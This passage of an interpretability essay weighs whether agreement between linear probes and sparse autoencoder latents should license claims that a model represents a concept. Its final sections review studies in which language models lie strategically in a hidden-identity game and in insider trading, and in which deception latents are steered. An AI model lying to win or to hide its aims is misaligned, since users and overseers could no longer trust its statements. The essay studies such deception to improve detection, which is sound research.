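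In Marks's view, sparse probing doesn't test whether a dictionary is clear and complete. The same example fits this view, since a perfect dictionary fails with one latent and only ties with the linear probe when it uses all five. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction, which lost accuracy even with every latent available.

Marks also disagrees with Nanda about what the negative results are evidence against. He accepts that poor reconstructions and unclear latents are problems specific to autoencoders. But when a simple baseline outperforms an autoencoder, he mostly concludes that the task needs less interpretability of any kind than people thought. He counts a linear probe as such a baseline if it is used only as a classifier and nobody examines its direction. Arthur Conmy, another author of the DeepMind post, agreed with most of this but thought autoencoders had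 delivered too little for the effort put into them.

Marks thinks a better test is a problem where nobody has labels that isolate the concept. He and his colleagues had studied a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies, trained on data in which gender and profession were correlated. They removed the latents that a person judged to be about gender, without using data that separated the two. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well, so the task was easier than expected. He argues in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour. He also argues, in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, that solving even a toy problem that nobody else can solve is evidence that an insight is real. Comparisons with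 a linear probe rarely meet this standard, because the labels used to train the probe already solve much of the problem.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who co-led the DeepMind work, no longer expects autoencoders to find the model's true directions. In a comment on Smith and colleagues' post, he groups them with unsupervised methods such as clustering, which are useful for a first look at a model but leave things out and draw boundaries in odd places. He thinks a supervised method will probably work better once a researcher has a hypothesis. On this view, a gap is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Similarly, clustering newspaper articles by vocabulary might produce groups for football and tennis but none for sport, even if the newspaper has a sports section.

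Clusters can still reflect real structure. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* compared its autoencoder with principal components, which also need no labels, and took their agreement as evidence that the structure belongs to the model's representation. But if Rajamanoharan is right, a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Another reader of the DeepMind post suggested that the model's concept may differ slightly from ours. The latent might track "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of perhaps 0.98 with harmful intent as the datasets define it. A linear probe trained on our labels would then score higher, but we would learn more about the model from the latent. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead of the labels, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

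Suppose that half of 1,000 prompts are harmful according to our labels and the model's own concept differs on 50 harmful and 50 harmless ones. The linear probe matches our labels exactly, the latent matches the model's concept exactly, and the model refuses whatever its own concept covers. The ranking then depends on what the researcher asks them to predict:

| | AUC for our labels | AUC for refusal |
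|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Latent | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The researcher would have to use both classifiers without retraining them. A new probe trained on refusals would match the latent here and might well beat it on real data, but it would no longer probe for harmful intent. Refusal is also an imperfect measure of the model's concept, because a jailbreak can make a model comply with a request it represents as harmful. It would be safer to test several behaviours that should depend on the concept, such as refusing, adding a warning and answering a direct question about whether the request is harmful.

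## Agreement as a condition for claiming that a model represents something

We could require that a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder latent both find a concept before anyone claims that a model represents it. Under a weaker version of this criterion, we should be more confident in the claim when the two methods agree and less confident when they disagree.

Either form of the condition needs a definition of agreement, since a probe and a latent can be equally accurate yet classify different examples correctly, have different directions, or have different steering effects. Similar AUCs are the easiest standard to meet, especially in a small test. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked in Qwen3.6-27B for a latent that separates entities the model knows from entities it doesn't. The best latent had an AUC of 0.814 and a probe one layer later had 0.887. Vicentino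 calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but the latent's 95% interval runs from 0.731 to 0.898, so the test had little power to detect a gap of this size. A usable criterion would set a maximum gap and require enough examples to detect a larger one.

### Robustness and its critics

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we have good reason to believe in something when we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Independent methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Wimsatt also warned that this support is illusory when the methods share a hidden assumption.

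The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned a similar idea into a test in 1959. Someone who measures anxiety with a questionnaire should show that its results agree with those of a different kind of measure, such as ratings by acquaintances, and agree less well with measures of other traits. Campbell and Fiske called these two requirements convergent and discriminant validation. The agreement criterion, as stated so far, requires only convergent validation.

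Jacob Stegenga objected in 2009 that different kinds of evidence often disagree, and that appealing to robustness gives no guidance when they do. The strong form of the criterion does give guidance, because it requires researchers to withhold the claim. But it requires this whether the disagreement comes from the model, the labels or a badly trained autoencoder.

In 2018 Jonah Schupbach proposed that methods are diverse enough for their agreement to add support if the new result could have ruled out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. For example, when the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that the motion was a sign of life. Inorganic dust also jiggled, which ruled out that explanation in a way that testing more kinds of pollen could not have.

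Because a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, finding a latent that matches the probe helps rule out the possibility that the probe has only fitted accidents in its training labels. It does not help rule out the possibility that both methods detect something correlated with the concept, such as question marks, or that the model never uses the information.

### How independent the two methods are

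A probe and a latent are computed from the same activations, and both are based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. Researchers also usually choose the latent using the same labels they used to train the probe. In absorption tests, they choose it by its similarity to the probe, so the selection itself produces some of the agreement.

Two measures derived from the same activations can agree with each other without matching human judgements. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared how typical people find the members of a category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin) with how similar a model's activations are for the member and category words. They measured similarity between raw activations by cosine, and between sets of active latents by the share of latents the sets have in common. In Gemma 3 270M, the rankings from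 latents matched those from raw activations more closely than they matched human judgements, and their correlation with human judgements was around zero for most categories. Agreement between the two measures is therefore evidence about the activations, but it provides little evidence about whether the activations match the human concept.

#### The best of many latents

Picking one latent from thousands can also produce agreement by luck. Take 50 positive and 50 negative prompts and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, none of which has anything to do with the concept. Each latent has an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of

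√((50 + 50 + 1) / (12 × 50 × 50)) ≈ 0.058.

The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about four standard errors above the mean. The best latent therefore reaches an AUC of about 0.5 + 4 × 0.058 ≈ 0.73 by chance. This calculation assumes independent, continuous scores, but real latents overlap and are usually zero, both of which lower the figure. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the best latent would reach about 0.55.

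Testing on held-out prompts rules out latents that scored well by chance, since an uninformative latent falls back to about 0.5, but it doesn't rule out latents that track a cue correlated with the concept in both the training and the test data. If the harmless prompts in both sets end in question marks, a latent that detects question marks will pass the held-out test. A probe that has learned the same cue will agree with the latent on almost every prompt because both are detecting punctuation.

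#### Dictionaries that are partly random

Another way to measure how easily agreement arises is to repeat the search in a dictionary that has learned less. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary autoencoders, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and training can't change them.
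- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions are random, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions start out random, and each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The restricted versions did surprisingly well. In one comparison, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a classifier on the single best latent was right about 70% of the time with the ordinary dictionary, 70% with the frozen decoder and 65% with the frozen encoder. Automatic descriptions of the latents predicted where the latents fire with an accuracy of 0.90 for the ordinary version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

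The team also tested editing, for instance whether changing latents can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The ordinary dictionary scored 0.72–0.74, and the soft-frozen one scored up to 0.78.

However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, leaving room for a learned component of length 0.6. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept, while a soft-frozen one can reach about 0.6. That is within the 0.51 to 0.84 range Henry found for the best-matching latents in the same model.

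The two fully frozen versions are better tests, and they did clearly worse than the ordinary version on editing (0.57–0.63) and explained variance (0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85). For single-latent classifiers, the frozen encoder is the fairer comparison, because these classifiers use the encoder's output and the frozen-decoder version still trains its encoder. The ordinary version beat the frozen-encoder version by only five percentage points on these classifiers.

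A latent that separates labelled examples moderately well is weak evidence that the dictionary has learned the concept. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) applies the same criticism to removing personal data from a model's output. It also cites a 2025 finding that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produce latents that look about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so an interpretable latent can come from the text alone.

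### How much agreement should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows what these problems do to the criterion. Say a probe already reads concept C well, and we think it is as likely as not that the model represents C. A good latent turns up with probability 0.8 if the model does represent C and 0.4 if it doesn't. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Then

P(C | agreement) = 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67,

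P(C | disagreement) = 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

Dependence between the methods weakens both updates. Suppose that in some share of cases a common factor, such as label quality, determines the outcome, and that the methods then agree with probability 0.6 whether or not the model represents C.

| Cases that the common factor decides | Agreement if C | Agreement if not C | P(C) after agreement | P(C) after disagreement |
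|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A shared cue that always makes the two methods agree weakens agreement as evidence that the model represents C, but doesn't weaken disagreement as evidence against it. Suppose the cue is present in half the cases, so that the chance of agreement is 0.9 if the model represents C and 0.7 if it doesn't. Starting from a confidence of 0.5, agreement raises it only to 0.56, but disagreement still lowers it to 0.25, because disagreement can occur only when the cue is absent.

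Poor dictionaries mostly weaken the evidence from disagreement. If absorption and splitting reduce the chance of finding a latent for a represented concept from 0.8 to 0.5, disagreement lowers our confidence that the model represents the concept only from 0.5 to 0.45. The lower chance may be more realistic, given how often latents miss concepts that probes detect.

The strong form also ignores prior evidence. With the original numbers, a claim that was 90% likely to be true because of earlier interventions is still 75% likely after a disagreement, yet the strong form forbids it. The strong form also allows a claim that was 10% likely beforehand and is only 18% likely after an agreement. The weak form treats both cases correctly, but it is then ordinary reasoning about evidence and not a rule for what researchers may assert.

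### Telling neighbouring concepts apart

We can use Campbell and Fiske's second requirement to find errors that agreement can't reveal. For example, deception and role play often occur together, and we could measure each with a probe and a latent. The table below gives invented correlations between each probe's scores and each latent's activations over a set of test passages.

| | Deception latent | Role-play latent |
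|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Role-play probe | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The deception probe has a correlation of 0.60 with the deception latent but a slightly higher one with the role-play latent, so both deception measures may simply respond to fiction. A researcher who looked only at deception would miss this and report that the two methods agree. If the off-diagonal correlations, which are between different concepts, were 0.15 and 0.10, the same 0.60 would be good evidence that the methods pick out deception in particular.

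Campbell and Fiske also compared different traits measured by the same method. If the two probes correlate at 0.7, each correlates more strongly with the other than with the latent for its own concept. A likely reason is that the researcher trained both probes on the same collection of stories.

The probes that Mueller and colleagues trained met a requirement of this kind, since each was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. The sparse autoencoder latents mostly met it when read but failed it when steered. A researcher making a causal claim therefore needs a second table that shows how steering each direction (rows) changes each concept (columns).

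### Stability across training runs

A latent can also result from chance in a single training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two autoencoders once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

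"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that only 42% of latents were shared between autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Training longer increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. TopK autoencoders were less stable across seeds than ReLU ones. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the others.

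Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had excellent descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

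According to the DeepMind team, every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Latents in different Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore be similar partly because of this shared starting point.

Newer methods are more stable. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with FISTA, the search algorithm that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used. Its method, ConSDL, also re-estimates the strengths of the chosen directions without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise shrink them, and penalises directions that are active together and nearly parallel.

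In simulations with 3,072 to 12,288 concepts in 768 dimensions, ConSDL recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' learned dictionaries had failed at this scale.

On real activations, Choi and colleagues could measure only consistency between runs. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, 17.6% above the average for six kinds of autoencoder but only 1.9% above the best of them. The strengths had an average correlation of 0.78, 13.3% above the best competitor. All the models had activations of only 768 numbers, so these gains may not carry over to large language models.

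In the simulations, consistency had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. But Choi and colleagues caution that consistency doesn't by itself establish recovery. All runs use the same text and objective, so they can share an error, such as absorbing the same concept.

More stable dictionaries did not agree better with human labels either. Choi and colleagues tested single latents on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. ConSDL's average AUC was 0.73 on Pythia 160M, matching the best autoencoders, and 0.74 on GPT-2 Small, where the best autoencoder reached 0.75.

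This may be because ConSDL finds narrower concepts. In an image model, a ReLU autoencoder had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five related ones, for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. If the model itself uses these narrower directions, a better dictionary could fail the agreement test for "beer bottle" more often than a worse one, just as the flawless dictionary with five harmful topics failed.

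### What a better criterion would require

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For a causal claim, they ask for a stable unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Applied to "the model represents C", this suggests five requirements:

1. The researcher defines C, the test data and the passing score before seeing the results.
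2. She chooses the probe and the latent on one dataset and tests them on another with different accidental cues. She also repeats the whole search with shuffled labels and with a partly random dictionary.
3. Both measures separate C from the concepts most easily confused with it.
4. Changing the direction changes behaviour that depends on C, more than random directions of the same size do and without changing much else.
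5. The result holds in another training run of the autoencoder and on another sample of labelled data.

Some recent work on deception already meets parts of this list. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) preregistered four of its five experiments and published a history of its corrections. One analysis had matched records incorrectly across conditions, and the paper retracted an earlier interpretation of the results after the analysis was rerun.

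*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compares steering with a group of deception features to steering with many random groups of the same size, which show how large an effect to expect by chance.

Random controls can change the conclusion. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) subtracted several deception directions from a model's activations and had a judge rate how deceptive its answers were. For fabrications that nobody had told the model to produce, the average rating without steering was 6.2.

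| Direction subtracted | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From instructed deception, read at the prompt | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| From spontaneous deception, read at the response | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Six random directions | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

At strength 1, the direction from instructed deception reduced the rating more than any random direction did. At strength 1.5, the rating fell from 6.2 to 3.7, which is within the range for random directions. Subtracting the direction from spontaneous deception made the answers far more deceptive, the opposite of what its name suggests.

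Agreement between a probe and a latent is only one piece of evidence in this list. A probe direction that met the other requirements but had no matching latent would be stronger evidence that the model represents the concept than a probe and latent that agreed but met none of them.

#### Objections

Requiring a claim to pass every test on the list may be too strict. If a true claim passes each of five tests with probability 0.8, and the tests are independent, it passes all five only 33% of the time. A false claim that passes each with probability 0.4 passes all five 1% of the time. Passing every test is therefore strong evidence, but requiring it would reject two thirds of true claims. It makes more sense to report every result and weigh them together, and to require all five only for the most ambitious claims. Researchers whose claims pass fewer tests can still make narrower ones, such as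 "a linear probe detects C on these datasets".

The criterion also shuts out any concept that neither method can read along a single direction, even if the model uses it constantly.

The list also cannot settle every case. An intervention can still succeed for the wrong reason, and random directions of the same size are a weak control if ordinary activations rarely vary along them.

Precautions also shouldn't require agreement, even if claims about what a model represents do. If a probe suggests that a model is deceiving its users and no latent does, a developer shouldn't yet claim that the model represents deception, but she still has good reason to investigate before deploying it.

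### Deception latents and strategic lying

Two 2025 studies show why these requirements matter for claims about a model's mind. Both used Goodfire's autoencoder to steer Llama 3.3 70B latents with deception-related names, but their results suggest different conclusions.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a hidden-identity game. The model secretly leads one team and wins if the other players elect it. In the sixth round, they ask which team it is on. The rules forbid lying, but a newly elected president can forgive it. All 38 models lied at least once.

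The team then looked at Gemma Scope latents whose automatically generated labels mention deception. Of the five they name, only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably during the lies. Others, such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", mostly did not fire.

Steering more than 100 latents in Llama did not stop the model from lying. Steering a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering method worked.

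An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented lying but made the text much less coherent. Strengthening a latent for linking words in formal declarations led to guilty confessions. Strengthening the latent labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't lie. This last exception is hard to reconcile with the general conclusion that these latents don't control lying.

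The paper's subtitle calls current safety tools "blind", which goes beyond the evidence. The researchers found their latents by searching automatically generated names, which are often wrong, so a good deception latent could exist under another name. They did not train a linear probe on the same lies, so the study can't show whether the activations contained information about the lying.

Also, some of the test passages were lies that GPT-4 had written in an earlier experiment on insider trading. If a latent doesn't activate on those passages, that shows at most that Gemma doesn't detect another model's lies. The team acknowledges that it ran few trials and prompted the models to play ruthlessly to win.

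DeLeeuw and colleagues report better results from latents they selected without using names. They gave Llama 149 insider trading prompts and compared the latents' average activations when the model made the trade and when it refused. The two groups formed visible clusters, but the most informative latents had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". These latents may indicate only that a text is about carrying out a trade. With 65,000 latents to choose from and 149 examples, some could also easily separate the groups by chance, and the paper reports no test on held-out prompts.

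### Deception latents and reports of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used deception and role-play latents to study whether a model is sincere when it claims to have experiences. They told the model to focus on its own focusing and keep doing so, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly.

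Each trial suppressed or strengthened two to four of the latents together. The model generated a claim that it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 trials with strengthening.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were role-playing when it claimed to have experiences, strengthening these latents should have produced more such claims. They suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They don't conclude that the model is conscious.

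The study includes some tests of whether the effect is specific. After three other prompts, including one that asked the model to generate ideas about consciousness, steering in either direction produced no claims of experience, so the latents don't simply make the model say yes. Steering also had little systematic effect on violent, sexual and other content that models learn to refuse, which is evidence against the idea that it loosens safety training in general.

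The argument depends on the latents controlling the model's own honesty, and the evidence for this is weaker. Berg and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them strengthened. But a model can repeat a misconception without lying, so the test measures accuracy as well as honesty. The comparison also doesn't show whether suppression improved the answers or strengthening worsened them. Strengthening several unrelated latents at once might lower the score too, and the main text reports no control with random latents.

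Critics have asked whether the intervention switched off deception or something else. *The Secret Agenda* gives a reason to take this question seriously. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered a latent called "tactical deception and misdirection methods", which has the same name and is in the same model as one of the latents in Berg and colleagues' study. The model lied about its team whether they turned the latent all the way down or all the way up. If the latent controlled honesty, suppressing it should have made some difference.

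Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered at strengths of −1 and +1, outside the range of −0.6 to +0.6 that Berg and colleagues chose for its stability. Lying in a game on instruction may also work differently from answering a question about oneself. These latents may affect how the model talks about deception, personas and its own nature, but not whether it tells the truth, which would fit both studies. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest something similar, because steering sometimes changed the form of a lie without stopping it.

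| Test | DeLeeuw and colleagues | Berg and colleagues (main text) |
|---|---|---|
| The latents fire when the model lies | Mostly not | Not reported |
| A linear probe gives the same answer | Not reported | Not reported |
| Steering has the expected effect | Mostly not, with three exceptions | Yes, 96% against 16% |
| Random latents have less effect | Not reported | Not reported |
| Other behaviour stays the same | Often not; some latents made the text incoherent | Yes, on three other prompts and on disallowed content |
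| The result holds in a second autoencoder | Partly, since the Gemma and Llama tests differed | Not reported |

Neither study tests whether a probe and a latent agree. To test this directly, researchers would first train a deception probe on lies and honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B and check whether the disputed latents fire on the same lies. They would then steer with the latents, the probe's direction and random latents, all at the same strength, in both the game and the questions about experience. If random latents changed the claims of experience as much as the deception latents did, Berg and colleagues' interpretation would lose its main support.

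If only the deception directions changed the model's claims of experience, we would have good evidence that the model doesn't represent those claims as lies. This would not show that the claims are true. Berg and colleagues point out that a model could learn to describe experiences by imitating human writing without internally representing this as role play.
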